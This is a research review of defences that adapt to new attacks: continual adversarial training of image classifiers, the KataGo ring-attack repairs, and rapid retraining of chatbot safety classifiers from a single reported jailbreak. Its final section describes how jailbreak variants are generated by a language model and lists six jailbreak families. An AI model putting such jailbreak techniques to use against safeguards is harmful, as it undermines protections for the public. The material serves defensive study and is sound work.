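Dai and colleagues let the defender generate unlimited examples of each attack and keep training against old attacks. But a company that learns of an attack from user reports may have only a few dozen altered pictures, and privacy rules or storage limits may stop it from keeping earlier pictures. The 2025 conference version of *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* found that adversarial training increased forgetting on clean pictures in models that learn new classes over time, and listed a shortage of old data as a separate difficulty.

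Continual Adversarial Defense (CAD) learns from ten examples per class and stores almost nothing about past attacks. Anisotropic and Isotropic Replay (AIR) stores no old examples but needs a full training set for each new attack.

### Continual Adversarial Defense

*Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) says a defence must adapt to new attacks without forgetting old ones, learn from few examples, use little memory, and stay accurate on both clean and attacked pictures. The number of examples needed affects recovery time, because more attacks generally succeed while a larger set is being collected. In this scheme, web crawlers, security staff and users supply attacked pictures with correct labels, and an update begins once enough have arrived. The experiments do not measure how long this takes.

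CAD leaves the original classifier unchanged and adds a second network, the defence model. Its feature extractor turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer turns the features into class scores. The defender first trains the whole defence model on one well-known attack, PGD, the search in small steps that Mądry and colleagues used for adversarial training. The defender then freezes the extractor, and each later update trains only new outputs in the last layer, for four passes through the examples.

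CAD gives each new attack its own set of output classes. If CIFAR-10 numbers its classes from 0 to 9 and "cat" is 3, a cat altered by the second new attack becomes class 23. To produce the final label, CAD divides the number of the highest-scoring class by 10 and keeps the remainder, which is 3. It therefore doesn't have to learn differently altered cats as a single class. Before each update, CAD also discards any examples it already classifies correctly.

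A network can easily memorise ten examples per class without learning anything general. To limit this, CAD reserves room for future attacks during initial training by adding placeholder classes. It fills these with blends of features from different real classes, which pushes the real classes into tighter groups. The defender must decide in advance how many placeholders to add, and so how many future attacks to allow for.

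CAD keeps a record of each attack by storing one average feature vector, or prototype, per class. After nine attacks on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it has stored 90 prototypes and no images. Later updates mix copies of these prototypes with the new examples, which is a very compact form of replay.

The original classifier and the defence model both score each new picture. A small third network, the weight estimator, estimates whether the picture is clean or altered and sets how much each model's scores count. The weighting is needed because the defence model alone classified only 55.9% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, against 95.8% for the whole system. The drawback is that every picture passes through three networks instead of one.

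### CAD's results on similar and dissimilar attacks

On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in a hundred classes, CAD had 88.1% clean accuracy, 1.7 points below the undefended classifier. Its accuracy under each of nine attacks, measured just after the update for that attack, was between 81.9% and 83.7%. A version with plentiful examples and a separate defence model for every attack did at most 2.3 points better.

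However, those nine attacks are closely related, and all limit the change to each pixel. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, a defence model trained only on PGD averaged 71.9% on four attacks it had never seen. A second CIFAR-10 test used more varied attacks, including some that alter only a few pixels. Average accuracy over all attacks so far fell from 94.5% after the first attack to 78.2% after the ninth, while the version without limits on examples or memory finished at 95.2%. The limits therefore reduced accuracy by 17 points on the varied attacks but only slightly on the similar ones. These figures are averages, so union accuracy could be considerably lower.

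Wang, Ling and colleagues suggest that CAD may eventually need no further updates. Adapting to four real attacks raised its average accuracy on four unseen attacks from 71.9% to 77.0%. Adapting to artificially generated attacks instead raised the average to 86.1% after 20 updates and 88.7% after 30, with almost no gain from ten more. But the four unseen attacks also limit the change to each pixel, so the levelling-off is evidence about variations on a familiar attack. The decline to 78.2% is a better guide to how CAD would handle attacks of a different kind.

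### Pseudo-replay without old examples

Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, assume that the defender has deleted all earlier attacked pictures but still has the previous model. Their method, AIR, uses that model as a teacher and makes substitutes for the missing data out of the new attack's pictures:

$$X^{\text{IR}}=\mathcal{T}(X+\lambda r),\qquad X^{\text{AR}}=\alpha X+(1-\alpha)X^{\text{shuffled}}$$

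X is a batch of pictures altered by the new attack. In isotropic replay (the first formula), AIR adds random noise r, scaled by λ, and then applies 𝒯, which randomly rotates, crops, flips or erases parts of each picture. This disrupts the attack's fine pattern but leaves the subject, such as a cat, recognisable. The old and new models both classify the result, and training penalises the new model for differing from the old one.

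For anisotropic replay, AIR shuffles the batch and blends each picture with another, giving the first a random weight α between 0.3 and 0.7. The blends test the models on inputs that fall between classes, such as a mix of a lion and a tiger. Training again pulls the new model's output towards the old model's. Zhou and Hua first tried averaging the old model's outputs for the two original pictures, but this sometimes made training collapse, so they use its output for the blend instead.

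A third term encourages the new model to produce similar outputs for an attacked picture and its noisy copy. AIR adds all these penalties to the ordinary adversarial training loss for the new attack and updates the whole network.

The reasoning is that old and new attacks both make small changes to the same kinds of picture. If the two models agree on all slightly altered versions of a picture, they should also agree on those made by an old attack. Random changes seldom produce the worst case, though, so agreement on them does not guarantee robustness. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, a later paper, argues that AIR may fail when attacks differ greatly.

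### Why the order of attacks matters

Zhou and Hua used PGD as the hard attack and FGSM as the easy one. FGSM takes a single large step instead of the many small ones PGD takes. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. "Last layer only" means they froze the feature extractor after the first attack.

| Order of training | Method | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, then PGD | Ordinary adversarial training | 34.90 | 35.21 |
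| | Last layer only | 52.85 | 24.88 |
| | AIR | 53.39 | 44.12 |
| PGD, then FGSM | Ordinary adversarial training | 60.24 | 17.14 |
| | Last layer only | 44.54 | 42.51 |
| | AIR | 52.26 | 43.00 |
| Both together | Joint training | 49.81 | 42.56 |

The ordinarily trained model forgot the first attack in both orders, but it forgot more when the harder attack, PGD, came first. It ended about 15 points below joint training on FGSM when FGSM came first, and about 25 points below on PGD when PGD did. Zhou and Hua suggest that a model can fit an easy attack too narrowly, and the 60.24% under FGSM is consistent with that. The forgetting looks worse under AutoAttack, which the paper covers in its supplementary material. After training on PGD and then FGSM, the ordinarily trained model classified only 0.17% of pictures correctly, compared with 29.33% for AIR's model and 34.71% for a model trained on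 PGD alone.

The last-layer results are relevant to CAD, which also freezes its feature extractor. Features learned from an easy attack worked poorly against a hard one, whereas features learned from PGD worked fairly well against FGSM. CAD's choice of PGD as the first attack therefore probably matters a great deal, and the method may work poorly if a later attack is much harder. Zhou and Hua criticise CAD's evaluation for neglecting the order of attacks.

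Changing an attack's strength has a similar effect. When the same attack came first with a large permitted change and then with one a tenth of the size, accuracy under the stronger version was afterwards only 10.89% with ordinary training, compared with 29.09% with AIR and 36.57% with joint training.

AIR also helped when a classifier was trained in turn on PGD, FGSM, a visible patch over part of the picture, AutoAttack and finally clean pictures. It finished with 68.28% accuracy under the patch attack, against 34.23% for ordinary training, so pseudo-replay can preserve robustness to at least one very different attack. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 2.3 points lower than with ordinary training. In a shorter sequence that also ended with clean pictures, it was nearly eight points lower (76.66% against 84.59%).

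AIR's accuracy fluctuates during training, and Zhou and Hua recommend monitoring it to select a better model. A defender who has deleted all earlier examples could not monitor accuracy against the old attacks.

### The two methods side by side

| | CAD | AIR |
|---|---|---|
| New examples needed | 10 per class, with labels | A full labelled training set |
| Kept from earlier attacks | One feature list per class and attack | Only the previous model |
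| Retrained at each stage | New outputs in the last layer | The whole network |
| Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 95.8% after four attacks | 76.73% after FGSM, 75.75% after PGD was added |
| Earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 | Average over all attacks fell from 94.5% to 78.2% over nine | FGSM accuracy went from 51.48% to 53.51% when PGD was added |

AIR is no help to a defender with only a hundred examples. CAD can update from that few, but it makes little use of a large set. Neither paper gives training times in hours, but CAD's updates must need far less computation, since they train part of one layer on 100 pictures for CIFAR-10 or 1,000 for ImageNet-100. AIR has to attack the current model throughout training and also run the old model on every replayed picture.

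CAD's much higher accuracy mostly reflects an easier test. Its attackers know the original classifier's architecture and training data but not that a defence exists, and they prepare every altered picture against that classifier, not against the defence model or the weight estimator. The definition of continual adaptive robustness requires each attack to target the model currently in use, so CAD's figures do not show whether it would meet that standard.

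If an attacker could make the weight estimator treat an altered picture as clean, the answer would come mainly from the original classifier, which was right at most 0.2% of the time under the ImageNet-100 attacks. CAD's results are still evidence of how it would handle people who copy a published attack without studying the target, but they provide little evidence of how it would handle an attacker who responds to the repair, as the opponent of the Go program in the next section did.

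AIR's main tests are more demanding, because FGSM and PGD attack the tested model directly. For AutoAttack, Zhou and Hua sometimes used pictures prepared on a substitute network. A model that AIR had trained on PGD and then on such pictures classified 75.20% of them correctly. The 29.33% and 34.71% given above are so much lower that they probably come from direct attacks on the tested models. The models were trained differently, so the gap does not cleanly measure the effect of attacking directly, but it suggests that a defence can look more than twice as robust as it is when the attack is prepared on another network.

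Direct attacks can also be too weak. *SHIELD* (Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) lists a continual-learning method that correctly classified 76.5% of rotated handwritten digits under PGD but only 11.9% under AutoAttack, using figures from *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (2024). A good test would also include an attack designed around the defence. *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (2023) did this for a model learning new classes by building the model's score correction into the attack. The model stayed robust, but the correction also made the attacks weaker, especially AutoAttack.

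### Later methods and re-tests

In *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024) tested SSEAT, a method that keeps 1,000 old pictures. It selects pictures that the model classifies with varying degrees of confidence, and trains the new model to match the old one's predictions on them. After five attacks on CIFAR-10, the model had 81.92% clean accuracy and between 74.10% and 78.35% under each attack. Using ten times as many new examples per stage raised accuracy under PGD from 75.35% to 92.13%, but lowered clean accuracy from 81.50% to 78.80%. The attackers in these tests had no access to the model.

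The routing method mentioned in the previous section, *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, stores only the average and spread of past features. It keeps a large pretrained network frozen and trains small added components, along with a selector that picks which of them to use for each picture. On ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes, after five attacks in sequence it had 70.34% clean accuracy and at least 67.38% under every attack. SSEAT had 61.01% clean accuracy and at most 59.41% under any attack. Routing also needed about 40% less memory and computation.

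That lead shrank when the hardest attack came first: routing kept 24.12% accuracy under that attack, against 21.76% for SSEAT. The five-attack result may also overstate how well the method works. AutoAttack left its accuracy less than two points below its accuracy on unaltered images, which suggests that the altered images were not made against the updated model.

Krukowski and colleagues ran the most direct re-test of AIR, following its sequence of clean pictures, FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-100. Their method, SHIELD, calculates how far the network's scores could move if every pixel changed by up to a set amount, and trains the network to be right even in the worst case. It does not train on attacked examples. A second network generates separate weights for each stage from a short stored code.

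| Method | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR, as published | 47.08 | 27.34 | 23.04 |
| SHIELD | 46.25 | 28.36 | 27.82 |
| Joint training, as published | 45.33 | 30.23 | 21.25 |

SHIELD gained nearly five points under PGD and lost less than one on clean pictures, with a smaller network. However, in its main experiments the model receives the stage each test picture belongs to, which a real attacker would not provide. In a separate CIFAR-100 test with new classes instead of new attacks, accuracy under AutoAttack was 63.08% when the model had this information and 15.17% when it had to infer the stage. Training on that sequence of classes took 2 hours and 10 minutes.

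In the newest work, *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) return to CAD's problem of scarce examples. They represent each past attack by several clusters of features instead of a single average, and draw artificial features from those clusters during later updates. They report higher accuracy than earlier methods on both clean and attacked images from ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100. According to the supplementary materials, the artificial features resemble those of real attacked images more closely than features drawn from a single cluster do, and the method still beats SSEAT when both start from the same pretrained model.

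## A Go program retrained against an opponent that keeps learning

A repair that stops a published attack may still fail against someone who studies the repair and tries again. The most thorough test of this used Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture groups of enemy stones by enclosing them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program searches ahead. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move. KataGo's December 2023 network needed only 64 visits per move to exceed the highest human rating on record.

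Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's network, but had no access to its weights. After 20 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day), the adversary could trick KataGo, when it played without search, into ending the game too early by passing. With a hand-written rule against early passing, KataGo won all 1,000 test games against this adversary.

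Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the repaired program and found a much more serious weakness. The adversary lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and captures the whole ring. This cyclic attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% at ten million visits, a search that can take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

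The adversary is otherwise a poor player that loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. Finding the attack took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues estimate is 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

### KataGo's repairs and the attacks that followed

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began running 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost 50 games out of 50, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

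Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained two new adversaries against KataGo's December 2023 network, which never lost to the original adversary. One used another variant of the ring and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The other used a new trick, the gift attack, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones. This second adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits but did much worse above about 1,000.

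Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Against the May 2024 network, the ring adversary's win rate was down from 65% to 3% and the gift adversary's from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then used 293 GPU-days to train a third adversary, which makes a bigger ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

The first repair took several hundred million training steps to work, or roughly two months at KataGo's pace that winter. The second took at most about three months after the new positions were added. Neither figure includes the time between discovering the attack and starting to train on it. KataGo was still vulnerable to some form of ring attack in May 2024.

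The repairs did not visibly weaken KataGo in ordinary play. Its estimated Elo rating at 64 visits rose slightly between December and May, from 3,951 to 3,967. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of games. But KataGo also got far more ordinary training over those months, which could have hidden a small loss of strength.

That ordinary training also makes it hard to say how much compute the repair took. KataGo's training between the two networks took about 8,000 GPU-days, 27 times as much as the next attack, the third adversary. But only a few tenths of a per cent of KataGo's practice games started from attack positions, so the repair itself may have taken about 25 GPU-days, less than a tenth of what that attack took.

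### Nine alternating rounds

Wu's first priority was a strong Go program, but Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some strength for robustness, so they took KataGo's 2022 network and alternated between retraining it and retraining the adversary. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. In preliminary tests, the defender often became much weaker at ordinary Go when self-play made up 80% or less of the training data, and learned to resist the attack more slowly when self-play made up 95% or more.

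The defender quickly learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and it kept beating all the earlier ones. It did not show the forgetting seen in the image classifiers, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. This amounted to replay, although Tseng and colleagues had not planned it.

After the ninth round of retraining, the defender lost about 3% of games at 300 visits to the adversary it had just trained against. Tseng and colleagues then retrained that adversary for 1,005 GPU-days, and it won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Two more adversaries, trained without access to the defender's intermediate versions, won 81% and 91% at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The nine rounds therefore made the program harder to beat when it searched deeply, but did not stop the best adversary.

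At 4,096 visits, the defender ended 107 Elo points below the 2022 network and lost 66% of the games between them. It was still far stronger than any human. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go has no fundamental trade-off between ordinary strength and robustness, since a perfect player would be both strong and robust. If so, the loss of strength came from this training method rather than from robustness itself.

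The nine repairs took 282 GPU-days in total, while the nine attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. This comparison favours the defender only if somebody else supplies the attacks. Here the defender also had to train the eight practice adversaries that came before the last repair, which took about 4,110 GPU-days. The defence therefore took roughly 4,400 GPU-days in total, and an attack that took 1,005 GPU-days was enough to break it.

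### A change of architecture

KataGo's networks were convolutional, so each layer combined information from neighbouring points on the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly, for 563 GPU-days of self-play. They did not train it against ring attacks, so the experiment mainly tests Wu's explanation rather than a repair.

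The original adversary won only 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits, so convolution is not the cause of the vulnerability. The low starting win rate doesn't show that the transformer was robust, because the same adversary had won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two Go programs with no special defence. As with the image classifiers, an attack trained against one network can do badly against another.

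The transformer reached the level of top professionals, but even with 16 times as many visits it was more than 1,000 Elo points below the 2022 KataGo network. Tseng and colleagues concluded that transformers seemed less suited to Go. That has changed. KataGo released its own transformer networks around the end of July 2026, and *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, describes significantly stronger analysis at essentially the same speed. The new networks' strength does not show whether they resist ring attacks, because the 2022 network was also superhuman.

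The table compares the main results. "Added computing" is the computing the attacker used to develop the new attack, excluding what was used to train the adversary it started from. The last column includes both, and gives the total as a share of the computing used to train the network under attack.

| Network attacked | Old attack wins | New attack wins | Added computing (GPU-days) | Attacker's total share |
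|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% (32 visits) | 47% (4,096 visits) | 1,155 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096 visits) | 1,098 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096 visits) | 75% (4,096 visits) | 293 | 9% |
| After nine rounds | about 3% (300 visits) | 59% (4,096 visits) | 1,005 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) | 409 | 467% |

### Why the repairs did not add up to a cure

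People see the various ring attacks as one trick, and anyone who can beat one can beat the others, but KataGo seems to learn each variant separately. Rings are probably rare when the program plays itself, so ordinary training does little to teach it a general rule about them. An adversary tends to settle on one shape that works and repeat it, so the defender gets thousands of examples of that shape and few of any other. With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues also mainly suspect self-play, in which the program only ever faces an opponent that plays as it does.

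Whether KataGo recovered depends on what counts as one attack. If each adversary is a separate attack, KataGo recovered within months from the original one and from the two trained against the December 2023 network. Tseng and colleagues report no such recovery from the adversary that beat the May 2023 network or from the one with the bigger ring. Continual adaptive robustness also requires each attack to target the model currently in use. The nearest equivalent to such an attack in Go is the whole procedure of training an adversary against the current network, and Tseng and colleagues found that this produced a successful adversary against every defence they tested.

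If alternating rounds of attack and retraining converged, they would reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) proves that they may never converge, even in a simple classification problem with some fragile features, like the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' example. If the attacker reverses a fragile feature, the retrained classifier may learn the reversed association, and the attacker can then restore the feature. At an equilibrium, the classifier ignores the fragile features and is robust.

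Each new KataGo defender still beat all the old adversaries, so the rounds did not cycle like this, but they showed no sign of ending. For practical purposes, the process would be over once a new successful attack took more resources than any realistic attacker has, but a failed attack is weak evidence that this point has been reached. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did badly, which could have been mistaken for a successful defence. The ninth adversary later beat those versions of the defender too, so the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck in training.

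### The case for more optimism

Tseng and colleagues think their results suggest that attackers have the advantage. But they also think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully, because blocking any fixed attack takes little compute. The bottleneck is finding the attacks. They propose search methods that use less compute and training schemes that maintain a varied population of opponents. They also suggest defences that update while an attacker is still learning, whereas KataGo's attackers always practised on a frozen copy.

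Wang and colleagues had already noticed that, after the first repair, the attacker needed more training for each percentage point of win rate, and they thought that much more adversarial training might make attacks infeasible. The nine-round experiment gives this some support. Its last adversary was trained for 7,337 GPU-days, more than three times as much as the original adversary, and won far less often. KataGo's own repairs point the other way, since the attack on the May 2024 network needed much less added training than the one on its predecessor. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to a slow training schedule and bad luck in the earlier attack. There are too few attacks, with stopping points that differ too much, to estimate reliably yet how the training an attack needs varies with the effort put into repairs.

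### How far the lesson carries beyond Go

Go is a good test of robustness because its rules are exact. Every game has a winner, so it is clear whether an attack succeeded, and the attacker can only make legal moves. KataGo also played better than any person. The results therefore show that high average ability does not guarantee robustness, and that a program can beat old attacks almost every time and still lose heavily to a new one.

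Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications. That is plausible for a chatbot, which has to handle far more kinds of input, but its defenders also have some advantages. A chatbot can decline a suspicious request, whereas KataGo must answer every position with a move. A company can also limit queries or close an account long before an attacker gets as much practice as a KataGo adversary gets against a frozen copy of the program. But once the adversary had found the trick, Wang and colleagues' expert could use it without such access, so one well-equipped attacker could find attacks for many others to use. Win rates in Go are also a poor guide to harm elsewhere, because an adversary that wins 3% of its games has failed, but an attacker who succeeds 3% of the time could do serious harm by trying thousands of times.

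### Experiments since 2024

강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. The match tested KataGo's ordinary strength rather than the repairs.

A small experiment in quantum computing showed the same pattern as in Go. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an attacker against a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Adversarial training cut the attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, while the network's accuracy without an attack fell from about 96% to 94.5%. A retrained attacker then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successes.

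Researchers now run similar alternating rounds on language models. The defender could win by refusing everything, so *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) mixes harmless requests into the defender's training and rewards helpful answers to them. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) updates the attacker twice for each defender update, and the attacker makes 16 attempts at each of 96 forbidden tasks before each of its own updates. The paper studies the attacker's loss of variety during training, the same problem that left KataGo with a narrow set of examples.

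In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed public data on adversarial training of language-model classifiers. The computing needed to push attack success below 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the size of the model, so a model ten times as large needs about four times as much. The computing needed for the original training grows faster, so defence takes a shrinking share of the total. This is more encouraging than any of the Go results, but it describes the computing needed to reach a fixed target, not a contest in which the attacker also uses more. Canale also cites evidence that attacks gain more from extra computing than adversarial training does. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) likewise found that larger models were not consistently harder to attack, and its results fit earlier evidence that added computing predictably helps the attacker.

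## Safety classifiers retrained from a single observed jailbreak

KataGo's repairs failed partly because its training data held thousands of examples of each attack with hardly any variety. A company that runs a chatbot may start with only one jailbreak that a user has reported. In November 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed having a second language model write variations of such jailbreaks. They built a test called RapidResponseBench to compare five repairs that use these variations. Anthropic has since adopted the approach for its safeguards.

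### Generating variants of one jailbreak

A jailbreak that people share usually consists of a reusable disguise and the forbidden request inside it. Peng and colleagues keep the disguise and change the request. They give Llama 3.1 70B the observed jailbreak and a different forbidden request. The model first summarises how the jailbreak works, then writes a new prompt that applies the same strategy to the new request. They call this jailbreak proliferation. It differs from automated red-teaming, which looks for attacks that nobody has seen yet.

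Many of the variants are poor copies. In one case the model was meant to produce a disguised request for bomb-making instructions, but it generated a question about making an emergency warning device from household items. A harmless question like this enters the training set labelled as an attack, which could train a classifier to block similar questions.

The benchmark covers six attack families: automatic rewording, hiding the request inside another task, asking the model to relax its rules, very long prompts, gradual steering over several turns, and encoded text. The researchers ran each family on 100 forbidden requests to supply the observed examples, and on 100 others to test the repair. They then ran an altered version of each attack, which the defender had not seen, on a further 100. The generating model made 1,000 attempts to produce variants of each family.

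The attacks targeted GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all of which are now old. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, screened requests before each model answered. Harmless requests came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

### Five repairs compared

| Repair | What the defender does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text rules | A model writes a text pattern for each attack and tests it on harmless requests. Any match blocks a request. | Strong on the same attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
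| Fine-tuned classifier | Retrains Llama Guard 2 on the attacks and an equal number of harmless requests | Best on both kinds of attack |
| Classifier on embeddings | Converts each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trains a simple statistical model on the lists | Much weaker on altered attacks |
| Retrieved examples | Shows Llama Guard 2 the five stored attacks most similar to the current request | Held up better than text rules when attacks changed |
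| Defensive suffix | Adds a reminder of the main model's principles to the end of the request | Sometimes better on altered attacks than on the originals |

After one observed example per attack family, the fine-tuned classifier cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for altered versions. Training made one pass over about 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and as many harmless requests, and adjusted only a small set of added weights.

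If an altered attack worked 60% of the time before the repair, a 93.6% reduction would leave it working about 3.8% of the time. A persistent attacker whose attempts were independent would then have an even chance of at least one success in 18 tries, so closing accounts after several blocked attempts would add useful protection.

Generating more variants of the observed jailbreak made the fine-tuned classifier much harder to beat. When Peng and colleagues generated none and filled the training set with copies of the observed jailbreak, 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over original and altered versions. When they made 1,000 attempts to generate variants per family, about 1.3% did. Both training sets were the same size, so the improvement came from variety. A more capable generating model also helped, though unevenly. Going from the weakest model to the strongest lowered the attack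 success rate against the fine-tuned classifier by about 40%.

Other repairs gained less from the extra variants. Attack success roughly halved for text rules and for the classifier on embeddings. With no variants, the defensive suffix outperformed both text rules and the fine-tuned classifier, but it barely improved as the number of variants grew. A suffix could still serve as a stopgap during the first hours.

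### Holding the refusal rate down

A safety classifier scores each request and blocks those that score above a threshold. Retraining on thousands of attacks tends to raise all scores, including those of harmless requests. Peng and colleagues therefore reset the threshold after training so that the system refused as many requests as before.

Suppose a system refused 20 of 1,000 harmless requests before retraining, with the threshold at 0.5. After retraining, 35 of them score above 0.5, so the defender raises the threshold to 0.7, which brings refusals back to 20. An attack that scores 0.9 is still blocked, but one that scores 0.6 now gets through. Raising the threshold blocks fewer harmless requests but misses more attacks, so it works well only if retraining has widened the gap between the scores of attacks and those of harmless requests. Here it evidently had, because attack success fell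 steeply while refusals hardly rose.

Refusals of harmless requests rose a little, as with every repair in the comparison. One likely reason is that the researchers set the threshold on the training data. A classifier usually gives lower scores to harmless requests it has trained on than to new ones, so a threshold that looks right on the training data blocks slightly more of the new requests. The small rise may also make the method look better than it is. Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on WildChat, so fine-tuning taught it what WildChat requests look like as well as what attacks look like.

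WildChat is also an easy test for mistaken refusals, because the researchers used a version from which automatic filters had removed inappropriate content. A nurse asking about overdoses or a student asking about viruses is more likely to be blocked by mistake, and a low refusal rate on filtered everyday requests is weak evidence of how often this happens.

### Conditions for relying on the method

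RapidResponseBench measures how many examples a repair needs, but not how long the repair takes. It also leaves out the hardest step, which is noticing a jailbreak so that the company has an example to work from. Peng and colleagues assume that the company can recognise a successful jailbreak after the answer has gone out, using a check too slow or too expensive to run live. In the experiments, a large language model made that judgement.

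The researchers also fixed the attacks in advance, choosing six families and one alteration of each. Nobody studied the repaired classifier to look for a way round it, and the Go experiments showed how much such study can matter. The long-prompt attack gave a small sign of this here too, because it failed completely until the researchers adapted it to Llama Guard 2 as well as to the main model. They acknowledge that attackers who know how a rapid response system works may be able to design attacks around it.

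Peng and colleagues say that for this defence to work in practice, a company must hear of new jailbreaks before malicious users can exploit them. Monitoring and rewards for reports both help, especially if most people who find jailbreaks mean well and use methods similar to those of malicious users. The company also needs procedures and automated systems to test and release a repair quickly. The repair must generalise to the changes attackers make, which they think probably requires a large computing budget to generate variants. They also say that no single failure should be catastrophic, a condition outside the repair team's control.

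### Noticing new jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how quickly real jailbreaks change. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A classifier trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

They then retrained the classifier every week on its own past verdicts, without new human labels. The share of missed jailbreaks fell from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This worked as well as having people label every past request. Most of each week's new jailbreaks resembled older ones closely enough for the classifier to label them correctly, and training on these examples allowed it to recognise the next week's jailbreaks.

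The method fails when an attack is entirely new, because the classifier labels it harmless and then trains on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor for such cases. It removes the suspected disguise from a request, applies it to other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. The monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%, worse than the retrained classifier, but it caught some machine-generated attacks that the classifier had missed.

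The study suggests sending the monitor's findings to human analysts, since too many are wrong to use for automatic retraining. The analysts could still have a heavy workload, because a 1% false-positive rate on a million harmless requests a day would produce 10,000 false alarms daily. The jailbreaks came largely from public websites, and the study assumes that attackers do not know about the classifier. Both probably make jailbreaks appear to change more gradually than they would with a determined opponent.

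### Use in Anthropic's safeguards

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company retrains the classifiers that guard its models on variants of newly discovered jailbreaks, and aims to do so within days to weeks. It began with Claude Opus 4, whose classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. The company cites work by Peng and colleagues as an important reason to believe fast repair is feasible.

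Anthropic also ran its own test, on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier classifier. It split the prompts by date, generated variants of the first half and trained on them. The attack success rate on the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic than RapidResponseBench because people wrote the later attacks while looking for anything that worked. However, some of those attacks may have reused methods from the first half, and none were aimed at the retrained classifier.

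Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but releasing it could take days. The new classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic expected that adding harmless advanced biology to the training data would largely solve this.

In the same 2025 report, the company predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. If each jailbreak lasted ten days, the longest the company usually takes to adjust a classifier, that would mean at most one every 50 to 100 days.

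Anthropic wrote in a February 2026 risk report that it knew of no public universal jailbreak against these classifiers since their launch in May 2025. It had learned of some privately, through its bug bounty and outside testers, and had fixed all but the most recent, but the fixes had taken longer than it had hoped. If a skilled attacker kept a jailbreak secret, Anthropic could not fix it until someone else found the same weakness.

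According to the risk report, Anthropic looks for jailbreaks through a bug bounty that has more than 100 participants a month and pays up to 45,000 dollars for a new universal jailbreak. It had given less priority to offline monitoring, in which more powerful classifiers examine conversations afterwards, because it had not found the results actionable enough. Peng and colleagues assumed this kind of after-the-fact detection. Anthropic still lists offline monitoring among the cybersecurity safeguards for Claude Fable 5, which returned with a new classifier in 2026.

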